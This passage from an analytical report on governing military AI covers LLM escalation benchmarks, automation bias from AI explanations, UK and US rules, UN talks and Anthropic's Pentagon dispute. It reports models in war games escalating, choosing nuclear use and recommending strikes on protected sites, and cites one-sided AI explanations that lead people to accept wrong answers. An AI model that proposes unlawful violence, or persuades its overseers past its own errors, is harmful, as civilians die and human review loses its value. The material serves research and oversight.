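Earlier research on escalation met a similar objection. Drinkall adapted the code of *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which Rivera and colleagues had five models play rival nations. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose extreme violence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results from 2025 for 12 later models. But *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that careful prompts and settings let users substantially influence escalation, which is a fair reply as long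 as someone checks which prompt the army uses.

Drinkall's simulation also has no human staff. In a real headquarters, a lawyer or targeting officer might remove the refugee camp from the target list, so the figures describe what a model might propose rather than what an army would do. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a 2024 experiment found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China, which suggests that staff would need to correct some of a model's proposals.

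Military versions of a model may behave differently from public ones. Drinkall thinks the risks may persist because developers find it hard to remove what a model has learned. Extra training on military law could still reduce these risks, but compression could increase them. When Li and colleagues compressed one small model to save memory, its share of lawful recommendations fell from 31 to 7.5 percent. Certifying the full version of a model would therefore give little assurance about a compressed copy on a soldier's laptop.

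Results also do not carry over reliably to a supplier's next model. In the 2025 benchmark, Gemini 1.5 was one of the three models that most often recommended force to the United States and Britain. Gemini-2.5 attacked the fewest civilian targets in Drinkall's simulated wars. In the nuclear benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose both peace and nuclear use more often than any other model, though it chose nuclear use only 1.9 percent of the time. The tests differ too much to show a trend, but an army should not assume that a new version will behave like its predecessor.

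Despite these weaknesses, such tests are probably the best check available before use. Nobody can run trials with real strikes, and exercises with officers are too slow to repeat after every software update. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers and found that all five repetitions agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, an inconsistency that a few demonstrations would have hidden.

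An army also learns more from a failure than from a pass. If a model in a war game proposes bombing a hospital, its developers have a specific problem to fix, whereas a pass may only mean that the test was too easy or too obvious. Armies could make a pass more informative by testing the exact version they will use, with officers and lawyers taking part, and counting how many unlawful proposals reach the commander.

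### Reviewing an argument

An officer can check a classifier's label against the picture, but checking a plan also means judging the reasons given for it, and good prose may make that harder. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) reports an experiment, led by the US Army Research Laboratory, in which 320 people predicted incomes or exam results with an AI's help. Written explanations did not make participants' decisions more accurate, but did make them follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, which looks like automation bias.

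Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people science problems that were too hard for them to solve, along with an AI's answer. Half the answers were wrong. Their published rates imply the following:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for it | 75% | 58% |
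| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues call one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative. That is a little harsh, since these explanations raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. Seeing both sides appeared to help, but each group had only 25 people, so the benefit needs a larger test. Still, the result suggests that having the software generate arguments against its own plan could be an easy safeguard.

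Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than weak arguments. In WARBENCH, models usually broke the law because they had not recognised the relevant limit, so an unlawful plan might never mention that the target building is a hospital. A list of options can also be incomplete. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed answers to some arms-control questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 cases and each time proposed conditional cooperation, which was not on the list.

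A counter-argument from the same model may leave out the same hospital that the plan left out. An officer who first lists the protected sites nearby and a few options of their own can compare the plan with that list, but writing it takes some of the 19 minutes the software was supposed to save.

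## From ethical principles to procedure: the British defence rules

An army can count on a model's plan being checked only if checking it is somebody's duty, not just a careful officer's habit. The UK Ministry of Defence has tried to derive such duties from ethical principles. It published five principles in 2022 and a rulebook for applying them, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, in 2024.

Both documents rely on transparency, since people can hardly correct a bias they cannot detect. But an explanation that helps an operator or an investigator may also help an enemy, and a supplier may keep parts of a system secret even from the ministry that buys it.

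### The principles Taddeo and colleagues proposed

Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence*, proposed five principles:

- **Justified and overridable uses.** An organisation should weigh the risks and benefits before it adopts AI, and be able to reverse the decision.
- **Just and transparent systems and processes.**
- **Human moral responsibility.**
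- **Meaningful human control.**
- **Reliable AI systems.** People should monitor a system throughout its use, because slight changes in its inputs can badly degrade it.

The ministry funded the research, and two of the four authors worked at its laboratory, Dstl. The principles cover support work, such as logistics, and non-physical attacks, such as cyber operations. Taddeo and colleagues left physical attacks, including the use of AI to identify targets, for later work.

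They take justice to mean that a system must not discriminate unduly or lead to breaches of just war theory, the philosophical tradition behind much of the law of war. To find such failures, they want audits of the people and software involved in a decision. They also want two kinds of transparency. Traceability lets an investigator reconstruct who supplied the data, built the model and chose to use it, while explainability concerns why the system gave a particular output. They think traceability is of limited use without explainability.

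They offer two ways to assign responsibility. The "linear" one follows the chain of command, and is fair only if commanders understand the system and its risks. The "radial" one holds everyone in the network fully responsible for a bad outcome, even if nobody intended it or did anything wrong individually. Its purpose is to make everyone more careful, not to distribute punishment. At Minab, it would cover the people who maintained the databases as well as the commanders who approved the strikes. But it can only work on people who have the power to change something. An analyst who shared full responsibility with the general who set the pace would be close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

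Control requires, at minimum, a person who understands how the system works and can switch it off in time. Ideally, that person would also have legal and ethical training, so that letting the system run is an informed decision. Taddeo and colleagues rule out "fire and forget" uses of AI.

### The ministry's version

The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) covers similar ground but applies to everything from office software to weapons.

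| Taddeo and colleagues | Ministry of Defence | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Justified and overridable uses | Human-centricity | The ministry adds that it may be unethical *not* to use AI |
| Just and transparent systems | Bias and harm mitigation; understanding | The ministry separates fairness from transparency |
| Human responsibility; meaningful control | Responsibility | The ministry makes control part of responsibility |
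| Reliable systems | Reliability | Little |

Human-centricity requires the ministry to consider everyone a system affects, expressly including "targets of military action". The document treats bias less consistently. The principle covers people affected by a system, but the list of challenges describes bias as a risk of disproportionate harm to "certain groups of users", which excludes people such as a migrant worker whom software mistakes for a fighter.

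The ministry accepts that people can control a system either by supervising it live or by setting its limits in advance. Its example is a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than a person can react. Hawley makes the same argument for Patriot's automatic mode, and it is just as reasonable here, but it would be a poor reason to automate the choice of stationary targets.

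The ministry consulted more than 100 experts over 18 months. It also set up an ethics advisory panel, whose members include Taddeo. The panel helped draft the principles, but it has no formal decision-making power and had no part in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

### Questions for a drone that ranks the wounded

ATRACT, a British university project, is developing a drone to help medics on the battlefield. According to Edge Hill University, it is meant for a medic who cannot easily move between several casualties and must decide whom to treat first in the ten minutes after injury. If the drone underrates the injuries of one group, members of that group may die waiting for treatment, even though the drone attacks nobody.

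The project turned the ministry's principles into tasks for its own developers. Lee, Kenning and colleagues, in *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, include these:

| Principle | Some of the tasks |
|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Let medics repeat the assessment and update a casualty's status; guard against relying on the drone too much or too little |
| Responsibility | Let medics reject the drone's advice; decide who answers for errors |
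| Understanding | Record which data and which model produced each recommendation |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Prevent discrimination by race, sex or age, including in the part that reads facial expressions |
| Reliability | Count false positives and false negatives, and have people verify them |

The checklist adds three principles: beneficence, justice and non-maleficence. Under justice, it states that a badly wounded civilian should come before a less seriously wounded allied soldier. It also covers dangers particular to war, such as a drone that reveals the position of the medic and the wounded to the enemy.

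Developers mark each section of the checklist as done, partly done, not done or not applicable, then write a detailed account as an audit record. This procedure is much more useful than a principle alone, because a missing override is easy to notice. The items on bias are harder to verify, since developers must ensure that the drone does not discriminate but the checklist sets no threshold.

Suppose the drone correctly recognises 90 percent of badly wounded men but only 70 percent of badly wounded women, because its developers had few images of women in pain. If the test includes 90 men and 10 women, the overall result is 88 percent, which sounds good. A developer could mark the accuracy requirement as met without noticing that the drone overlooks women three times as often as men. A usable rule would require separate results for each group and state how large a gap is acceptable.

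Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) argue in *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* that trustworthiness comes from governance, documentation and oversight as well as code. Theirs is a position paper about an unfinished system, so it cannot show that the checklist made the drone fairer.

### The same drone under JSP 936

If the British Army decided to adopt such a drone, it would have to follow the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the first part of JSP 936. The rules apply from the moment anyone identifies AI as a possible solution. The project team must take legal advice, identify everyone the drone could affect and assess the ethical risks. The resulting risk rating determines who has to approve the project:

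| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organisation itself, in this case the Army |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Critical | The ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, a minister |

The rating reflects the risk that remains once safeguards are "in place and working as intended". For example, a team might first rate the drone as a major risk because hurried medics could follow a wrong ranking. If the team then lists training against automation bias as a safeguard and assumes that it works, the rating may fall to moderate, which would let the Army approve its own project. The West Point experiment could not establish that such training works, so an approver should ask for evidence from medics using this drone.

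During development, the team must record where all the data came from and check the data, the algorithms and the model for unwanted bias. It must keep separate data for training, testing and final verification. It must define the conditions in which the drone is meant to work and show that the drone behaves safely outside them. For a triage drone, these conditions might specify the light, the weather and the kinds of injury.

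Each major part of the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer. All of these posts had been filled by 2025, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. When developers hand a system over to its users, the senior officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. Each organisation's executive board must also give the second permanent secretary, the civil servant in the table, a yearly statement of ethical assurance backed by evidence that auditors can check.

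Approval is not permanent. If developers retrain the drone on new images, they must test its old abilities as well as its new ones, because a model can lose one skill while learning another. If the Army wants to use it after an earthquake instead of a battle, the team must re-examine who controls and answers for it. A change that alters the overall risk requires a new ethical assessment. If a system behaves unacceptably in use, the Army must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

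Under JSP 936, anyone who uses AI to produce a document must say so clearly in the document. In the case of the Chinese ship, officers who received the false report would then at least have known that a chatbot had contributed to it. Common office assistants are exempt, but only where the risk from the resulting material is low, and a report about nuclear components is hardly low-risk.

The rulebook is less strict than its many uses of "must" suggest. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that cannot comply may adapt the requirements if they assess and manage the extra risk. The second part, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not public in mid-2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for project teams made with Dstl. Outsiders could therefore learn that a rating decides who approves a project, but not how a team should determine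 that rating. JSP 936 is to be reviewed at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026.

### Predicting a system and understanding it

"Transparency" can refer to two kinds of knowledge. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a 2020 report for UNIDIR, Arthur Holland Michel separates predictability, which is how well people can anticipate what a system will do, from understandability, which is how well they can grasp why it does it. A medic may know from experience that a drone is usually right in daylight without knowing how it works. An engineer may understand every rule in a simple program and still fail to predict what it will do among smoke, decoys and other machines.

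JSP 936 mostly accepts prediction in place of explanation. It acknowledges that an individual decision by a learning system may be impossible to explain in human terms, and states, "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." It therefore relies mainly on testing.

There is a good case for this. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that patients recover. A wounded soldier would reasonably prefer a drone that is right 95 percent of the time, even if no one can explain its decisions, to an explainable one that is right 80 percent of the time.

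But a prediction is only as reliable as the test behind it. If a drone makes no mistakes on 300 casualties, its true error rate is probably below 1 percent. If only ten of the 300 were women, its error rate for women could still be as high as about 26 percent. War also produces conditions that tests did not include. Patriot performed well against ballistic missiles, but in Iraq it had to operate among many friendly aircraft.

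Understanding how a system works helps most where testing is limited. An analyst who learns that a system treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of membership can see the problem before anyone counts the errors. The analyst needs to know which features the system relies on, but doesn't need a full account of the neural network. This partial understanding is particularly valuable in targeting, where performance figures are unreliable because investigators may never establish who the dead were.

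### Explanations that also help the enemy

Different people need different explanations. A medic needs to know within seconds that the drone ranked a man low because its sensors detected his movement but not the wound under his coat. An investigator needs the images, the model version and a record of what the medic did. The public needs to know what the drone is for, how well it works on different groups and who is responsible for it.

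An enemy could use some of the same information. If enemy soldiers learn that the drone looks for people lying still, they can lay out decoys to draw medics into the open. Fighters can also avoid showing the features a targeting system looks for. In its 2022 principles, the ministry therefore calls absolute transparency "neither desirable nor practicable" and promises as much openness as national security permits.

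Secrecy can also keep information from people on the same side. Under JSP 936, a model built from classified data must carry at least the same classification as the data. A medic without clearance, or a doctor from an allied army, might therefore see the drone's ranking but not the material needed to judge it. When teams cannot give full access, JSP 936 says they "should" find other ways to reach sufficient understanding, but it uses "should" only for recommended practice.

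Commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse, because the ministry can negotiate access before it pays. JSP 936 requires the ministry to establish the origin of all training and test data, including data from suppliers, but says only that contracts "should consider" access to the data and algorithms. If a company refuses access, the ministry may have to verify something it has no contractual right to see. Some officials told SIPRI that they would not buy a system on those terms, and the simplest remedy would be to prohibit such purchases.

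Taddeo and colleagues accept that some scrutiny of suppliers must stay out of public view, but they want independent bodies to carry it out and to answer to the public for their judgment. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, add that an organisation can publish its criteria for withholding information even when it cannot publish the information itself. For the triage drone, the ministry could release error rates by sex and age while keeping the visual cues secret. Knowing that the drone is worse at assessing women would be of little use to an enemy and would help female soldiers and their medics considerably.

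This compromise works less well for targeting. An armed group might use a published error rate for one district or ethnic group to decide where to recruit or hide. Inspectors with clearance would then have to check the figures on the public's behalf, and people would have to trust the inspectors.

### When principles conflict

Reviewing the literature on governing AI, Blanchard and colleagues found five areas in which anyone who turns principles into guidance has to give something up:

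- **Stages of a system's life.** If guidance divides a project into too few stages, developers miss risks. If it divides the project into too many, they have to repeat the assessment so often that it becomes unmanageable.
- **Participants.** Consulting more of the people affected brings in more perspectives, but makes real participation harder and may conflict with secrecy.
- **Accountability.** A check before use can bring a system into line with the principles, while a report afterwards does more for openness and public trust.
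- **Auditing.** Internal auditors see more, whereas external ones are more impartial. Numbers are easy to compare but can hide conflicts that a written judgment would reveal.
- **Transparency.** Openness competes with the protection of sensitive information and with military necessity.

The principles can also conflict. Suppose the triage drone's developers find that its face-reading component causes the gap between men and women. Without that component, the drone recognises 68 percent of the badly wounded in both groups, down from 90 percent of men and 70 percent of women. This is fairer in one sense, but the drone now misses more of the wounded in both groups. The developers would therefore have to weigh reliability, which is a reason to keep the component, against non-discrimination. Better data on women might resolve the conflict, but collecting it takes time, and soldiers may need the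 drone now.

Blanchard and colleagues compare such principles to those of a constitution, which judges cannot apply to a hard case just by reading them again. They criticise earlier American guidance for leaving staff to decide how the principles apply when those staff may lack the expertise, and JSP 936 is open to much the same objection. It warns that teams will "almost always" have to balance the principles and tells senior officers to manage trade-offs between the principles and military needs, but it does not rank the principles or work through an example. A fixed ranking would probably be a mistake, since fairness between groups matters more for a triage drone than for a program that orders spare parts. Publishing decisions about hard cases, as courts do, would give later teams precedents to reason from.

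### Approving what has already been decided

Blanchard and colleagues also warn that, in an organisation with the wrong culture, ethics can become "a tick-box exercise to justify the existing decisions". They cite a study in which reading a code of ethics made no significant difference to how software developers and students answered questions.

The ministry's documents give critics some support. The 2022 statement aims to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI, and prefers exploring ambitious ideas to rejecting them at the planning stage. JSP 936 lists no unacceptable systems, because it holds that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. It says that a concept nobody could deliver ethically is possible but unlikely.

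This approach is sensible for general-purpose technology, since similar software might find a wounded soldier or a target. It is less convincing when people object to a particular purpose. Better documentation would not satisfy someone who thinks that no software should rank a whole population by suspected membership of an armed group.

JSP 936 bars teams from adopting AI that they cannot assure to an adequate level and requires them to halt any project that presents unacceptable ethical risks. The best evidence that these rules are enforced would be a list of projects that the ministry had stopped or substantially changed because of them. JSP 936 requires yearly statements to the second permanent secretary but does not require the ministry to publish such a list.

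A stronger panel could help. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024), the minutes of a January meeting, records that Taddeo had proposed an ethics board with more power to make decisions. The board could set limits on how far a project may fall short of a principle, depending on the risk. Officials said they were considering what they could learn from the proposal. At the same meeting, the panel discussed ATRACT and the danger of automation bias among medics. It could advise on both, but no one had to follow its advice.

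Proper assurance also takes money and skilled staff. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (May 2024) state that "Responsible AI is not free." If a project has no budget for testing on different groups, its ethics manager can do little except record that the testing is missing.

### Separating legal duties from ethical ones

Cockburn and Farrow (2026), in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, examine the practical difficulties of implementing JSP 936. One difficulty is that the same risk assessment covers both legal and ethical duties. A team may weigh an ethical aim against military need, but it must comply with a legal prohibition regardless of that need.

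The ATRACT checklist for the triage drone, for example, puts the badly wounded civilian ahead of the lightly wounded ally under the ethical heading "justice". But the Geneva Conventions and their protocols already require medics to set priorities on medical grounds alone. A manager who reads the item as an ethical preference may think that a commander can set it aside to get soldiers back into the fight. This would be a misreading, because the ministry states that its principles do not override the law, but listing the item under an ethical heading makes the mistake more likely.

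Bias in targeting raises the same problem. JSP 936 places it under an ethical principle, while Bruun and Bo think that the law of war may already oblige armies to address it. Separate lists of legal duties and ethical principles would make clear which items nobody may trade away. People would still need to use judgment, because the law uses terms such as "feasible" and "excessive", and lawyers disagree about whether the ban on adverse distinction covers targeting. A third list, of duties that may be legal, would be untidy but would show accurately that their status is uncertain.

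### British plans for faster targeting

These distinctions will matter more as Britain automates more of its targeting. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, and the government promised more than £1 billion for it. The UK government's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* announces a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to bring AI into front-line use quickly and on a large scale.

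JSP 936 would apply to a program in this network that recommends targets, because it expressly covers decision-support tools. It also calls for special attention to AI "in kinetic effects", meaning physical force, but it is less clear whether that phrase includes a program that only advises. The ministry's firmest promise, that people will always be suitably involved, concerns weapons that "identify, select and attack targets", a description that would not have fitted Lavender because it left the attack to people.

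The most relevant safeguard for such a program is therefore more modest. When AI supports an important or risky decision, JSP 936 says that a subject-matter expert should make additional checks on its output. The expert might notice that a target's database entry is ten years old, or that a phone now belongs to somebody else. But this too is a "should", so a headquarters under pressure for more targets could skip the check without breaking a mandatory rule.

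## How much human judgment must remain: the US directive and the UN talks

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon adopted this phrase in 2012, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, points out that the 2023 revision kept it unchanged and that it has been central to the American position at the UN. The directive uses "will" and "must" where JSP 936 often uses "should", but the revision again leaves the phrase undefined, as the Arms Control Association notes. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a missed opportunity.

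### Judgment without approving each strike

The US directive requires human judgment over the use of force, but a person need not approve each strike, because the directive sets out how the Pentagon may field autonomous weapons. A commander can exercise that judgment hours before an attack by deciding where the weapon may operate, for how long and against what. If the weapon cannot finish the attack within those limits, it must break off or ask an operator.

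Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of one model. "Fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous if operators' procedures maximize the chance that the missile finds only the chosen targets.

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the research chief before development and the acquisition chief before fielding.

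| Type of weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon outside the exemptions below, or a substantially changed version of an approved one | Required twice |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Exempt |
| Supervised weapon that defends staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against urgent or mass attacks, by firing at equipment | Exempt |
| Supervised weapon that defends deployed uncrewed vehicles or ships, by firing at equipment | Exempt |
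| Weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment | Exempt |

The deputy secretary can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent. Exempt weapons must still pass realistic tests and a legal review, and operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapons' functions on and off.

The directive covers only weapons. Maven, which helped select targets in Iran, therefore seems to fall outside it, and complying fully with the directive would not have required anyone to check the record of the school in Minab. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic adds that the directive does not bind the CIA or the police.

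### One sentence on bias

The directive incorporates five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The equitable principle is a single commitment to take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities". The directive does not define bias, name any group or set an acceptable gap between error rates, so narrowing a gap from 20 percentage points to 19 would count as a deliberate step.

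Before development, the three officials check only that plans exist to make the weapon consistent with the principles. Before fielding, they check that its use will be consistent with them. The directive requires two Pentagon offices to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements", so the protection against bias depends mostly on the requirements those offices write.

### After the 2026 AI strategy

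On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, head of what the government now calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy. In one section, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" about responsible AI. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the strategy required officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

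The directive appears to remain in effect, along with the principles, which are part of its text. A directive normally stands until the department cancels or replaces it, and no replacement seems to have appeared by early December. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, was still calling in July for an update to the existing definitions. This evidence is indirect, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy without asking Congress.

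The principle on bias looks the most vulnerable. The strategy also rejects AI models with ideological "tuning" and calls for tests of objectivity, so it treats bias as ideological slant rather than unequal error rates. Adding images of women so that software recognises them as reliably as men corrects an error, but a hostile official might call it ideological tuning.

Haste may also weaken the reviews. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials are hurrying to set up a command that Hegseth proposed only two months earlier. If the command needs many new weapons quickly, waiving the reviews for urgent need could become routine.

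### Control that responds to reasons

The campaign group Article 36 proposed "meaningful human control" in 2013 as a minimum for every weapon. The US directive's term "appropriate" sets no such minimum, since a government may decide that very little judgment is appropriate for a particular weapon. American officials prefer "judgment" to "control" because, as they argued in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve a machine's recommendations has control but exercises hardly any judgment. Their description fits the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced.

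The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave meaningful human control a more exact definition in 2018. They adapted a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control their actions if they act from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. For a weapon, this becomes two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
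- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to be watching at the moment of attack. A person ready to fire the weapon may lack control over it, and an engineer who worked on it years earlier may have some.

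The main difficulty is defining "relevant". If a commander wants to kill every man in a district, software that kills them all responds perfectly to his reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this result by requiring moral reasons, but an inspector must then settle a moral question before testing whether the weapon is under control. Tracking is also a matter of degree, because every system sometimes misses a relevant fact, and the theory sets no limit on how often this may happen.

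### A salvo of twelve missiles

Suppose a warship detects twelve missiles 40 kilometres away, each approaching at one kilometre per second. The crew has 40 seconds. If an operator needs eight seconds to judge each track, there is time to judge only five, even if the interceptors take no time to launch. A rule that a person must approve every shot would therefore keep the crew from firing at the other seven missiles, which could sink the ship.

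The directive allows the ship's defence system to fire automatically. The system does not need senior review because the ship has a crew, the targets are equipment and an operator can intervene. The captain exercises judgment by deciding when to switch on automatic mode and when to stop it.

Automatic fire can also satisfy the two philosophical conditions, tracking and tracing, but they are harder for the system and the captain to meet. The captain wants to stop the missiles without killing the passengers of an airliner. Software that classifies objects only by speed and direction cannot respond to the captain's reason to spare the passengers, so tracking fails whenever an airliner might be near. Tracing is satisfied if the captain knows about this weakness and checks the airspace before switching to automatic mode. It probably fails if the navy has only told the captain to trust the system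 and nobody else understands the risk.

The exemption depends on what a system is meant to attack, so it can cover a system that might hit an airliner by mistake. Patriot, which would probably qualify, shot down two friendly jets. The directive partly addresses this problem by requiring the armed services to watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. Moving from the open ocean to a busy air corridor should count as such a change, but a ship can make that move in a day, and testing takes much longer.

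### Whether a human should decide at all

Some people think human judgment is morally required, however accurate machines become. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines lack morality and mortality, so they should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, a person about to be killed is owed a decision by someone who can understand what killing means.

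However, artillery crews have long fired at map coordinates without considering the individuals there. Defenders of the requirement can answer that somebody at least decided to attack that place, but the commander of an autonomous weapon also decides where to send it. The argument is more persuasive for weapons that pick out individual people than for those that attack an area. It matters little for the missile salvo, because a correct shot there kills nobody.

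Others value human judgment only because it prevents errors. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that robots might one day follow the law of war better than soldiers. If so, a human veto could cause deaths, and how many would depend on the task. Suppose a reviewer catches half of a system's wrongful attacks but also blocks or delays a tenth of its correct ones. If the system selects fighters for a target list, some of them live a while longer. If it defends a ship against a missile salvo, about one in ten real missiles gets through, and each may kill dozens of sailors.

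One advantage of this view is that an army can test it. But the army has to count errors against civilians as carefully as missed enemies, and the cases in Gaza and Iran give little reason to assume it will.

Human approval may also reassure the public without protecting anyone. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, reviewed civilian policies that require human oversight and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what those policies expect. He argued that such policies also help agencies justify flawed software, because officials can point to the human who checks it. Green would require agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt a system that depends on it.

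Evidence about automation bias supports Green, but it does not show that approval is useless. In the West Point experiment, most participants did not switch to the AI's wrong answer. How much a reviewer catches depends on time, information and practice, and armies could measure it. Airport security services project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them. In an exercise, an army could add known civilians to a target list and count how many its reviewers remove. If they remove only one in ten, commanders should not describe human approval as a safeguard.

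### Agency spread across people and machines

Ingvild Bode, whose research on air defence led her to doubt that operators have much control, thinks that agency is distributed across people and machines. Software influences what an officer notices, which options seem available and how urgent they feel, and engineers and commanders have already shaped the software. The officer still makes a choice, but within limits that the system helped to set. Bode therefore considers it misleading to debate whether the human or the machine is in charge, as if they made decisions separately.

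This describes target lists better than the image of a person in a loop does. An officer who rejects one name from a list of 50 has judged only the people the software selected, and has never considered the thousands it left out.

Bode's account has a practical weakness. If agency is spread over hundreds of people and several programs, each person can claim to have had only a small part. Bode's description of how decisions arise does not make a program answerable for them, so armies would still have to name the person who answers for each stage, which is roughly what tracing requires.

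### The UN talks after November 2026

Negotiators at the UN talks have tried to combine the contested terms used by the United States and by campaigners. Drafts from 2025 refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which lets the required amount vary with the situation. This makes agreement easier, but a government could interpret the phrase much as the Pentagon interprets its own wording.

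In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, but they have not begun to negotiate one. Løvold reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva, which ended on 21 November, and in the end refused to accept the word "negotiate". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to both American and Russian opposition.

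States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be legally binding. Because the group works by consensus, any one member can block a recommendation to make it binding. A year earlier, 156 states had voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution aimed at future negotiations, and five, including the United States and Russia, had voted against. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions, but probably without the countries building the most advanced weapons.

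The group's draft goes a little further on bias than the American directive, mainly because it names automation bias, which the directive leaves to general rules on training and displays. The states behind the 2024 working paper have another chance to strengthen the text during two more years of drafting, but the consensus rule favours states that want weaker provisions.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a separate American initiative, has a wider scope that includes decision-support systems. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. Endorsing states pledge to minimise unintended bias and to train personnel to guard against automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and neither Russia nor China has joined, so it is mainly useful as a promise that citizens and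 allies can cite.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 there was no treaty and the US directive was flexible, so one of the few firm limits on autonomous killing was in a commercial contract. American defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

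In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and on 26 February it refused.

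The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations and said he would designate it a "supply-chain risk", a label intended for suppliers that might compromise government systems. He also told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. He formally made the designation on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against the company, e-mailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

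Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had used two laws. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) stresses that they confer different powers, and the courts reached opposite results:

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
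| Court | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
| Winner | Anthropic | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Position in late 2026 | Court has set the designation aside | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, had not given the company a chance to respond first, and had no basis for treating it as a saboteur. She also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

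The appeals court's majority held that a company's motive is irrelevant under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions for ever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and did not cover a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

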